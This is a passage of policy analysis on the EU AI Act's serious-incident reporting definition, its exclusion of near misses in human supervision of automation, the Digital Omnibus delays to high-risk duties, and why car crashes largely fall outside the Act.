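The Act's reporting rules are less useful for this purpose. Agarwal and Nene quote its definition of a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" covers harm that passes through a human reviewer. But the definition requires one of these results, so it excludes near misses, such as a supervisor sleeping through an error that causes no harm. Such cases may be the least harmful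 way to learn that a supervision arrangement is weak.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty to report serious incidents is also tied to high-risk systems, so few reports are likely before those dates. However, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

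Cars will remain largely outside these provisions even after 2028, because the EU regulates them mainly through its vehicle approval rules. A European crash like the one in Mountain View would therefore not automatically lead to a report under the AI Act. Anyone coding how the automation was supervised would have to rely on crash investigators and whatever the manufacturer chose to release.
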